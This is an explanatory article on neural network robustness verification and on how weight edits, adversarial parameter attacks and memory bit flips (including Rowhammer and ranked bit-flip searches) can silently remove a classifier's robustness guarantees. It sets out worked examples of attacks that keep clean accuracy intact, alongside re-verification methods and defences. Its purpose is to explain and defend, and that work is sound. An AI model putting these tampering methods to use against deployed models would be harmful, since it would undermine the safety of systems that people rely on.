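# How attacks and edits undo a neural network's robustness guarantees, and how the guarantees are checked again

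## What a robustness proof covers

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given set. Ordinary testing runs the network on a finite sample and counts the errors, while a robustness proof covers infinitely many inputs at once, such as all the images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Much of the interest in such proofs stems from the discovery in the early 2010s that a slight, deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate network err.

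A robustness proof holds for one network with one set of weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker may tamper with those weights, and engineers often change them to fix a fault, fit the network into less memory or train it on new data. An edit here means any change to a network's weights, structure or stored number format, whether hostile, defensive or routine. After an edit, the old proof describes a network that is no longer in use. How much of the guarantee survives, and how to check, depends on exactly what the proof established.

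### The network and the property

A classifier network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants called biases. Each neuron in a hidden layer then applies an activation function to its result. Verification research has concentrated on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Given the layout of the layers, the weights and biases determine f completely.

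The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction is correct as long as the margin is above zero. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to push the margin below zero, so that the network misclassifies it. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, which describes how the margin changes when each input number changes slightly. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, moves the result back into the permitted neighbourhood if the step has left it, and repeats. It is usually run from many random starting points. When this search succeeds, it produces an input that the network misclassifies, but such an input may still exist when the search fails.

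Proving that a network has no bad inputs requires an exact statement of the property it must satisfy. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) defines a safety property as a triple (f, X, P), where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and P is a set of permitted outputs. The property holds if f(x) is in P for every x in X. An input in X whose output is outside P is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the property false.

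Local robustness is a safety property where X is a neighbourhood of some input x₀ and P is the set of score lists in which the class predicted for x₀ has the highest score. The usual neighbourhood is the L-infinity ball of radius r, a box containing every input that differs from x₀ by at most r in each coordinate. If the network classifies x₀ correctly, proving local robustness means proving that the margin stays positive throughout the box, and any adversarial example in the box is a counterexample.

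### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a safety property or find a counterexample. In their report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) find that the strongest tools today combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain every neuron's value over X. When those ranges are too wide to settle the problem, branch and bound splits it into cases and bounds each one separately.

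Yang and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output y:

x₃ = 0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1
x₄ = 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂
y = 0.4·ReLU(x₃) + 0.6·ReLU(x₄)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the property is that y stays below 0.3. The first step is to compute bounds. Over the whole input box, x₃ lies between −1 and 0.8 and x₄ between −1.6 and 1.6. After the ReLUs, the two hidden values therefore lie in [0, 0.8] and [0, 1.6], so y is at most 0.4·0.8 + 0.6·1.6 = 1.28. This bound is well above 0.3, so it neither proves nor disproves the property. Each ReLU is also undecided, since its input can be positive or negative.

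The verifier therefore splits on x₄. In the first case, x₄ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and the bound on y falls to 0.32. This is still slightly too high, so the verifier splits again, on x₃. If x₃ ≤ 0, then y is 0. If x₃ ≥ 0, then y is the linear expression 0.4x₃. The assumption x₄ ≤ 0 also means that x₁ ≤ x₂, which limits x₃ to at most 0.4 and y to at most 0.16. This completes the proof for the first of the two x₄ cases.

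In the next case, x₄ ≥ 0 and x₃ ≤ 0. The solver finds the input (0.675, 0.05), for which x₃ = 0, x₄ = 0.5 and y is exactly 0.3. The property requires y to be strictly below 0.3, so this input is a counterexample, and the solver stops without checking the last case. A counterexample need not be the worst input. The corner (1, −1), which belongs to the unchecked case, gives a much larger y of 1.28.

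Other runs end in a proof, as in an example from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023). The verifier must show that a certain quantity in a network with four ReLUs never falls below zero. Its first lower bound on that quantity is −7. After four splits and nine rounds of bounding, the lower bound is zero or more in every remaining case, so the property holds.

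Real verifiers use tighter bounds than plain ranges. For an undecided ReLU whose input lies between l (negative) and u (positive), a common method replaces the function's graph with the triangle around it, where the output is at least 0, at least the input, and at most u(input − l)/(u − l). All the constraints are then linear, so a standard linear program can find the extremes. However, the triangle also contains points that no real input produces. A violation at one of those points is spurious, and the verifier has to split the problem further before it can decide.

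A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. In the half of the example with x₄ ≤ 0, the first bound was 0.32 although the true maximum is 0.16, so a tool that stopped there would have failed to prove something true. Splitting restores completeness, because the problem is linear once every ReLU has a fixed sign. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Good verifiers are fast because they avoid most of the splits.

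The 2026 competition shows the gap between complete and incomplete tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs PGD to look for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164.

The implementation of a provably sound method can still give wrong results. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. They also warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may count as valid or not depending on the numerical details of execution. The counterexample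 above is one of these, since its y is exactly 0.3. Strictly, f is the function that the deployed hardware computes, including rounding, but many verifiers analyse an idealised f in exact arithmetic.

### Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy

A proof of local robustness covers one input and its neighbourhood. To describe a whole classifier, researchers repeat the check over a test set and report a percentage. Three such percentages have similar names. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a particular attack, such as PGD with a stated radius. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

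A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its adversarial accuracy. Adversarial accuracy is an upper estimate because attacks sometimes miss counterexamples that a better attack would find. For example, one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks consists partly of problems with planted counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. Certified accuracy is a lower estimate because an input without a proof may still be robust.

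Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 8/255 (each colour value may move by 8 steps on its 255-step scale), one network has a clean accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on a further 1.34%. If its answers are right, the true robust accuracy lies in the narrow range between 35.49% and 36.83%. The ranges are wider at the smaller radius of 2/255. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% undecided, and a wider version of the network has 60.28% with 14.33% undecided. The verifier timed out on too many images to show which of the two is more robust.

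### ACAS Xu

Much of the work on edited networks uses the ACAS Xu networks, for which proofs are easier to obtain. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Katz and colleagues used an early prototype of these networks as their case study in 2017. The networks have been a standard benchmark since then, and the 2026 competition still included them.

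Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost determine which of the 45 networks is used. The inputs pass through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and the network then outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the sign of the margin is reversed. Each network has about 13,000 weights, compared with 138 million in the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition.

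An aviation engineer would recognise the ten standard properties. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and certain other conditions hold. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that no number of simulations can rule out bad inputs between the samples of a continuous function. Their verifier took 394,517 seconds (over four and a half days) to check Property 1, which concerns distant and slow intruders, on the 41 networks where it finished, and it timed out on four others. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each combination of network and property.

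They also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs and five radii. The results varied considerably between inputs. Around one input, the verifier proved robustness at every tested radius up to 0.1. The proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Around another, it proved robustness at radius 0.025 but found an adversarial example at 0.05.

A proof's value also depends on how well X and P are chosen. Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder, turned out to be flawed. It failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

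### New weights make a new statement

The verifier proved Property 2 for one network and refuted it for 35 others. The architecture, the kind of inputs and the requirement on the outputs were the same, and only the weights differed. The network is the first member of the triple (f, X, P), so a different f makes a different statement, which may be true or false regardless of the verdict on the old one.

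The two-input example shows this dependence. If its property is relaxed from y < 0.3 to y < 1.3, the first round of bounds proves it without any splits, because those bounds gave a maximum of 1.28. Raising the output weight from 0.6 to 0.61 increases the maximum to 1.296, so the property still holds. Raising the weight to 0.62 instead makes the property false, because the input (1, −1) then gives 1.312. The original proof used 0.6 in its arithmetic, so at least part of the calculation has to be redone to tell whether either edit preserves the property.

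Edits can also make a false property true. Yang and colleagues take the original version of the property, y < 0.3, and change the network's weights. A slight change leaves the property false, with a new counterexample near the old one at (0.714, 0.204), but a larger change makes it true.

They use "the incremental verification problem" for the general task of deciding whether a safety property still holds after somebody has modified a network to repair or attack it. Their formal version is narrower. It assumes that a verifier has already run on (f, X, P) and kept a record of its case splits, and that the edited network f′ has the same structure as f and differs only in its weights and biases. The task is then to decide (f′, X, P) using that record, as their solver DeepInc does. Re-verification is a broader term that means determining by proof whether the property holds for the edited network,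 with or without help from the old proof.

A revision to a large conventional program usually changes only a small part of it, so checks on the rest carry over. Ugare and colleagues point out that most updates to a neural network change weights across one or many layers. These updates include quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits), pruning (removing some weights) and fine-tuning (further training on new data). Complete verifiers had to start from scratch after each update, and Ugare and colleagues give this repeated work as the reason developers still judge a network mainly by its accuracy on a test set.

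An attack can lead to changes in a network's weights in two ways. The attacker can change the weights directly, for instance by flipping stored bits in memory or by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Or the attacker can change only the inputs, and the defender changes the weights in response. The ACAS Xu study contains an early case of such a response, though with a verifier in place of an attacker. Property 8 limits what one of the networks may advise when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". After about eleven hours, the verifier found an input on which the network broke this rule and disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Retraining produces a new f, so anything proved about the old network may not hold for the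 new one.

An adversarial input changes no weights, so it leaves a correct proof intact. The ACAS Xu input with an adversarial example at radius 0.05 also has a proof of robustness at radius 0.025. The two results are compatible because the adversarial example lies outside the smaller box. If an attacker found a misclassified input inside the smaller box, either the verifier made a mistake or the network in use is no longer the one it checked. The defender is more likely than the attacker to make the proof at 0.025 out of date, because the defender may retrain the network to remove the adversarial example at 0.05, which would produce weights that no verifier has checked at either radius.

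## Why a small change of weights can remove robustness and leave accuracy intact

Clean accuracy depends only on a network's outputs at the test inputs, while local robustness also depends on its outputs throughout a box around each input. Most points in such a box resemble nothing in the data, so a small edit to the weights can change the outputs there without changing those at the test inputs.

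### A worked example

The network in this illustration has 101 inputs. The input x₁ carries the signal and varies between 0.8 and 1.2. The other hundred, z₁ to z₁₀₀, are zero in all clean data, like corner pixels that are always black, but an attacker can set each of them anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The margin of the correct class is

margin = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(0.5x₁ + g·(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀))

where g is the weight on each of the hundred connections from the z inputs. Before the edit, g is zero. The margin is then 0.5x₁, which never falls below 0.4, so the network is robust throughout the box.

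Now suppose someone raises g to 0.03. On clean data the z inputs add up to zero, so every output stays exactly the same, and so does clean accuracy, however large the test set. But at x₁ = 0.8 with every z at 0.2, the z inputs add up to 20. The second ReLU receives 0.4 + 0.03·20 = 1.0, and the margin is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. The network misclassifies this input, so the robustness property that held before the edit is now false.

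Each z input shifts the margin by at most 0.2·0.03 = 0.006, which is harmless alone, but a hundred such shifts can add up to 0.6 and break the property. With n inputs of this kind, the lowest margin in the box is 0.4 − 0.2ng, so the property fails once g exceeds 2/n. For a single z input, this threshold is 2, which is larger than any weight in the original network. It falls to 0.02 for a hundred z inputs and to about 0.00065 for 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image.

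Testing with random noise would also miss this edit. If a tester sets each z to 0.2 or −0.2 at random with equal probability, most of the values cancel, and their sum typically has a magnitude of around 2 instead of 20. An error at x₁ = 0.8 requires a sum above 13.3, which happens less than once in a billion trials. PGD finds the error quickly because the gradient of the margin with respect to every z is −0.03, so each step raises all hundred values together.

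Further training on clean data would not repair the network either. The derivative of the margin with respect to g is minus the sum of the z inputs, which is zero on clean data, so gradient descent does not change g. The error could influence the weights only if the training set contained inputs with non-zero z values.

### The adversarial parameter attack

Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, turned this kind of edit into a general attack. They call a new set of weights "adversarial parameters" of the old set if it meets three conditions:

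1. The new weights differ only slightly from the old ones, for instance by at most a fixed amount per weight.
2. Clean accuracy is almost the same.
3. The edited network has many more adversarial examples.

The first two conditions make the edit hard to notice. Earlier attacks on weights were mostly meant to change the network's answer on a few chosen inputs. Here the attacker makes the network less robust around inputs in general, so that anyone can later exploit the weakness by supplying slightly altered inputs.

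Yu and colleagues score an edit by multiplying the fraction of clean accuracy the network keeps by the fraction of robustness it loses. An edit that removed all robustness without reducing clean accuracy would score 1. They count an edit as a failure if the network keeps less than 90% of its clean accuracy.

Their search for such weights runs the usual defence backwards. In adversarial training, developers use PGD to find a bad input near each training image and then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on those bad inputs. (The loss here is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability.) The attack uses the same inner search but adjusts the weights to increase the adversarial loss. After a preliminary phase that does only this, it minimises a ratio:

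total loss on clean inputs ÷ total loss on adversarial inputs

The ratio is small when the network does well on the clean inputs and badly on the altered ones next to them. Yu and colleagues chose a ratio because optimising accuracy and robustness as two separate goals would have been harder. A low ratio does not guarantee that accuracy survives, so they also need the 90% rule. After each step, the algorithm moves any weight outside its permitted range back into that range.

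### What the existence theorems assume

The same paper proves that adversarial parameters exist for certain networks. The simplest theorem covers one clean input x₀ and a network with one hidden layer, and its proof constructs the edit. Let n be the number of coordinates in x₀. There is always a vector v perpendicular to x₀ with entries between −1 and 1 and squared length at least n − 1. Yu and colleagues add either γv or −γv to the incoming weights of every hidden neuron, so no weight changes by more than γ. Because v is perpendicular to x₀, the added terms sum to zero there and the label stays correct. At x₀ + εv, which differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, the edit shifts each hidden neuron's input by at least εγ(n − 1).

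The worked example uses this construction, where v has a zero for x₁ and a one for each z. The shift is 0.2·0.03·100 = 0.6.

With many hidden neurons, the choice between γv and −γv at each one makes all their shifts lower the margin together. A wide enough layer then pushes it below zero. The theorem requires a width of more than

2A / (η·c·min{εγ(n − 1), b})

where A limits how far apart the class scores are near x₀, and c is a lower limit on the difference between two classes' output weights at any hidden neuron. At least a fraction η of the hidden neurons must have an output above b. The minimum appears because a ReLU's output cannot fall below zero, so the attacker can count on removing only b from each of those neurons.

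This theorem guarantees only that the edit preserves the label of x₀. To cover a whole dataset, the edit must use m directions, one for each class, that are all perpendicular to every clean input. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the clean data have a dimension below n − m. If the hidden layer is also wide enough, some edit within the bound leaves clean accuracy at least as high as before and gives at least half of the clean inputs an adversarial example within ε. The layer may need to be much wider than for a single input, though, because the guaranteed shift per neuron drops from εγ(n − 1) to εγ/m, a factor of about 30,000 for CIFAR-10.

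The proof by Yu and colleagues needs the data to lie in a flat subspace, which is a stronger condition than having low dimension. A curve that winds through space is one-dimensional, yet there may be no direction perpendicular to all of its points. Yu and colleagues consider the low-dimension condition clearly satisfied for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The stronger condition is plausible for MNIST, where some pixels near the corners are black in every training image. It may fail for CIFAR-10, because the photographs fill their frames and 50,000 of them could easily span all 3,072 directions. There may still be many directions in which the photographs vary very little. An edit along those directions would change clean outputs only slightly, so the mechanism could work in practice even where the theorem does not apply.

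The width condition also has a weakness, because the constant c must be a lower bound on the differences for every hidden neuron and every pair of classes. A wider layer has more of these differences, so the smallest tends to shrink and the required width grows. Yu and colleagues argue that trained weights behave like random numbers and so satisfy the condition, but their argument shows only that c is positive. A proof based on typical differences might avoid the problem.

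Two further theorems show how depth helps an attacker. The edit leaves every layer's output on clean data unchanged but makes the network's scores change more steeply around those data. Each layer adds to the steepness an attacker can achieve. With enough layers, some edit within the bound makes the robustness measure as small as the attacker likes, provided that certain limits on the network's slopes still hold as it gets deeper. The version for a whole dataset also requires the clean data to lie in a low-dimensional subspace at every layer.

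The robustness measure in these depth theorems is an estimate, calculated by dividing the margin by the size of its gradient. It equals the distance to the nearest error if the network stays linear over that distance. The estimate is exact in the worked example, where the margin at x₁ = 1 is 0.5 and the edit reduces the distance to the nearest error from 1 to about 0.14. In a deep network the slope may level off a short way from the clean input, so a small estimate does not prove that an adversarial example exists nearby.

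### Random and targeted edits within the same bound

Yu and colleagues adversarially trained two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet56, on CIFAR-10. They allowed each weight to change by at most a set percentage of its own value and also altered the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. (The theorems and the worked example limit the absolute change instead, which allows a zero weight to change.) The attack used 500 images that the network classified correctly. For comparison, they also made random changes under the same limits. They measured adversarial accuracy with PGD at a radius of 8/255.

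The results for VGG19 were:

| Largest change per weight | Random edit: clean accuracy | Random edit: adversarial accuracy | Targeted edit: clean accuracy | Targeted edit: adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 80% | 45% | 80% | 45% |
| 2% | 80% | 39% | 78% | 38% |
| 4% | 80% | 37% | 77% | 30% |
| 6% | 79% | 36% | 76% | 22% |
| 8% | 78% | 35% | 76% | 10% |
| 10% | 78% | 34% | 77% | 8% |

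With changes of up to 10%, the random and targeted edits leave clean accuracies that differ by one percentage point, but adversarial accuracy is 34% after the random edits and 8% after the targeted ones. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have little reason to treat the edits differently.

The 45% and 8% were measured with PGD and are not certified, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. The edited network is fragile either way, but if PGD missed many adversarial examples before the edit, the true loss of robustness was smaller than 37 points. Yu and colleagues also used gradients, without a PGD search, to estimate the distance to the nearest error. That estimate fell by a similar proportion, from 0.0770 to 0.0143.

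The result was more extreme for ResNet56, which started with a clean accuracy of 83% and an adversarial accuracy of 49%. Random changes of up to 10% lowered these to 81% and 45.5%. The targeted edit raised clean accuracy to 87% and cut adversarial accuracy to 1%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so an edit that undoes its effect may restore some of it. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the edit had improved the model.

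Total size is unlikely to explain why targeted edits lower adversarial accuracy more than random edits under the same per-weight limit. The total sizes can differ, because a targeted edit may push many weights all the way to the limit. If the random changes were spread evenly between −10% and +10%, their typical size was about 5.8%. But a targeted edit with a limit of 4% lowered VGG19's adversarial accuracy to 30%, below the 34% that followed the random edit at 10%.

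Cancellation explains it better, as an extension of the worked example shows. Suppose the second ReLU is replaced with a hundred identical copies, each counting for one hundredth of the original. The network computes the same function as before, but it now has 10,000 connections from the z inputs. If an attacker sets all of these weights to 0.03, the lowest margin is −0.2 again. If each weight is instead set to 0.03 or −0.03 at random, the copies largely cancel one another, and the lowest margin is about 0.35. Both edits change the same number of weights by the same amount, and neither affects results on clean data, but only the first, whose changes all have the same sign, breaks the property. An edit's effect depends on its direction as well as its size, so measuring a small change in the weights does not show that the edit is harmless.

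Yu and colleagues also tried swapping pairs of weights within a layer, which leaves the layer's set of values unchanged, along with statistics such as its average weight. Swapping random pairs in 8 to 16 of VGG19's weight matrices cut clean accuracy to between 57% and 67%, a noticeable drop. Swapping chosen pairs left clean accuracy between 72% and 76% but cut adversarial accuracy to between 22% and 27%.

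At a limit of 2%, the targeted edit of VGG19 did little more harm than the random one, and Yu and colleagues describe the network as approximately safe against such small attacks. This applies only to attacks on the dataset as a whole. They also took 100 images that VGG19 classified correctly and for which PGD found no adversarial example, and computed a separate edit for each image. With changes of at most 2% per weight, every edit left its image correctly classified but created an adversarial example near it. A proof of local robustness also concerns one input, so this result is more worrying for anyone relying on a particular proof. However, these edits did not have to preserve accuracy on other images, so a normal accuracy test might reveal them.

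The experiments support the depth theorems better than the width theorems. Yu and colleagues added 32 layers to VGG19 and allowed weight changes of up to 4%. The deeper network's adversarial accuracy fell from 44% to 19%, while the original network's fell from 45% to 30%. The deeper network's clean accuracy also fell more, from 76% to 71%. Making VGG19 two and a half times as wide had almost no effect on the attack. Yu and colleagues suggest that much of the extra width is redundant.

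### How far the result generalises

All of these experiments use CIFAR-10 and two networks. A peer-reviewed version of the work, *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2023), reports that the attack also works on networks trained with various robust training methods and that robustness drops under various input attacks. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to PGD or to one way of training, though these results do not replace an independent replication.

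Independent work supports the point about direction. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) studied how weight changes affect the loss on adversarial inputs in adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They could test random changes of up to 0.5 times the size of each layer's weights, but when they searched for the most harmful direction, the loss rose quickly even at 0.005 times. One of the training methods they examined exposes the network to harmful weight changes during training, yet networks trained this way still looked very sensitive in those directions. These measurements do not show that accuracy would survive, because an edit that raises the adversarial loss may raise the clean loss too. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on accuracy alone, also found that random trials hardly ever come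 close to the worst change that a gradient-based search can find.

Accidental damage tends to be easier to detect. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set random weights to zero in a small adversarially trained MNIST network to imitate hardware faults. With no faults, clean accuracy was 98% and adversarial accuracy under PGD was 91%. With 40% of the weights at zero, the averages were 70% and 60%, and at 80% both were close to chance. The two measures fell together, so an accuracy test would have revealed serious damage. At the 40% fault rate, however, the standard deviation across the five runs was around 30 percentage points. Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that which weights fail can matter substantially, as well as how many.

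They also found that adversarial training made networks less tolerant of altered weights. These networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than naturally trained ones.

Smaller random changes can reduce robustness without lowering clean accuracy. In the VGG19 table, a random edit of up to 2% left clean accuracy at 80% but cut adversarial accuracy by six points. ResNet56 lost only about half a point under the same limit, so the effect depends heavily on the network. In Yang and colleagues' tests of their solver DeepInc, random edits left the verdicts unchanged. The evidence on routine, undirected edits is therefore mixed. They seem far less dangerous than targeted ones, but steady clean accuracy does not rule out a modest loss of robustness.

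Which weights change also matters for accuracy. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an experiment on ResNet-18, another image classifier, with CIFAR-10. Changing the weights of the top tenth of neurons by only 5% reduced accuracy sharply, while changing other groups made a negligible difference. In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) tested how many bits in a model's stored weights they could overwrite before performance suffered. On Android malware data, they found that neural networks tolerated much more overwriting than simpler statistical models. Neither paper measured adversarial accuracy, but both help explain why accuracy is a poor way to detect edits, since large parts of a network can change without affecting accuracy much.

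An attacker who can rewrite a network's weights has easier ways to do harm, such as replacing the whole network, but a reason to choose adversarial parameters is that they can pass the next accuracy test and stay in use. A crude replacement would probably fail that test. Besides write access, the attack requires someone who can supply adversarial inputs later, because ordinary noise rarely triggers the errors, as the coin-toss test in the worked example showed. It also succeeds only if the owner never compares the weights with a trusted copy, since that comparison would expose an edit in any direction.

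An attacker could realistically gain write access to a model's weights. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, point out that developers now distribute models through shared repositories, cloud storage and automated delivery systems, and that compromised models have already appeared in public repositories. They consider an attacker who alters the stored file before anyone loads it. Their defence, ParDef, rearranges and rescales parts of the network with a secret key, stores the weights in an error-correcting code and averages the outputs of several slightly noisy copies.

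One attack that Duan and colleagues tested spreads small changes over many weights. On a ResNet32 for CIFAR-10, it caused errors on 20% of the images that the unprotected network had classified correctly. ParDef reduced this to 5% against an attacker that adapted to the defence, and to about 10% when the attacker targeted several parts of the defence together. The protection lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Like Yu and colleagues, Duan and colleagues call this an adversarial parameter attack, but they count errors on unaltered images, which Yu and colleagues' attacker tries to avoid causing. A defence that keeps clean predictions stable may still let adversarial accuracy fall, and Duan and colleagues' experiments do not test for that.

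*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a particular network's robustness, which the existence theorems do not provide. For VGG19, the experiments give only a rough estimate of that size. An edit of 2% per weight was enough to break robustness around any one of the 100 selected images, while breaking it broadly across the dataset took changes several times larger.

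## Bit flips in stored weights

The adversarial parameter attack makes small changes to most of a network's weights, whereas a fault in computer memory changes very few weights but can change them by a lot. Memory stores each weight as a string of binary digits, and a bit flip changes one digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. How much the weight changes depends on which digit flips and on the number format.

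### How a computer stores a weight

Small devices often have little room for 32-bit weights, so developers quantise the network and store each weight as an integer of 8 bits or fewer. For a layer stored in Q bits, the step size Δ is the layer's largest absolute weight divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1. The quantiser divides each weight by Δ, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores that integer in memory. When the network runs, it multiplies each integer by Δ to approximate the original weight.

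Signed integers normally use two's complement, which works like ordinary binary except that the leading digit has a negative value. The digits of an 8-bit number are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 01010101 means 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this number to illustrate an attack. Flipping its leading digit gives 11010101, which means −128 + 85 = −43. Flipping the last digit instead would give 84.

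Flipping the bit worth 2ʲ changes the integer by 2ʲ, so the damage halves with each bit from the leading one to the last, as *SANAI* (2026), a proposal for protecting stored weights, points out. Flipping the leading bit, also called the sign bit, moves an 8-bit weight by 128 steps, half of the available range, and always to the other side of zero.

Floating-point formats behave differently because some of their bits encode an exponent. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) use the example of 0.5 in a 16-bit format. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, flipping the last bit of the fraction gives about 0.5005, and flipping the leading bit of the exponent gives 32,768.

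### A flip in a 4-bit network

Zhang and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. After quantisation to 4 bits, it computes:

h₁ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂)
y₁ = −1·h₁ + 0·h₂
y₂ = 0.8571h₁ − 0.1429h₂

For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. The outputs are (0, −0.1429), so the network predicts the first class.

The step size in the output layer is 1/7, so memory holds the weight −0.1429 as the integer −1. In 4-bit two's complement, that is 1111, or −8 + 4 + 2 + 1. (The conversion formula printed in the paper stops its sum one digit early, which would make 1111 equal to −5. The worked example uses the correct value.) An attacker who can flip one bit of this weight has four options:

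| Digit flipped | Stored digits | Integer | Weight | Outputs for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1111 | −1 | −0.1429 | (0, −0.1429) |
| Leading | 0111 | 7 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Next | 1011 | −5 | −0.7143 | (0, −0.7143) |
| Next | 1101 | −3 | −0.4286 | (0, −0.4286) |
| Last | 1110 | −2 | −0.2857 | (0, −0.2857) |

Only the flip of the sign bit changes the predicted class. The other three push y₂ further below y₁ and so increase the margin.

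Of the 32 bits in the network's eight weights, only two change the class at (1, 1) when flipped individually. One is the sign bit in the table, and the other is the sign bit of the weight between h₂ and y₁, which changes from 0 to −8/7. Flipping any of the other six sign bits leaves the prediction unchanged, so a bit's effect depends both on its position and on whether its weight influences the output at that input.

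A bit flip that doesn't change the outputs on a clean input can still break robustness around that input. The weight from x₁ to h₁ is −0.7, stored as 1001. Flipping its sign bit gives 0001, which is 0.1. At (1, 1), h₁ is still zero and both outputs stay the same. Before the flip, the network is locally robust at (1, 1) for a radius of 0.7, because h₁ is zero and y₂ is negative everywhere in that box. After the flip, the input (1.7, 0.3) gives h₁ = 0.08 and h₂ = 0.72. The outputs are then (−0.08, −0.034), so the network predicts the second class and the old proof no longer holds.

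### How memory faults happen

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and because the charge leaks away, the hardware regularly refreshes every row. If a program accesses one row many times in quick succession, cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster, and some change value before the next refresh. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program can cause it without permission to write to those rows, which may hold another user's data, so the risk is greatest on machines that several users share, such as cloud servers.

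Bits also flip without an attacker. Cosmic radiation causes occasional errors, and so does running memory at a low voltage to save energy, which *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) examines. An attacker may also be able to reach the stored weights without Rowhammer. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) lists other routes, including compromised firmware and malicious software with system privileges.

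### Ranked flips and random flips

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) began research on choosing the most damaging bits to flip in quantised networks. Its search runs the network on a small batch of images and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit. By the chain rule, this is the gradient for the whole weight multiplied by the step size and the bit's place value, so a bit ranks highly if the loss is sensitive to its weight and the flip changes that weight a lot. The search tries the top-ranked bit in each layer, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats.

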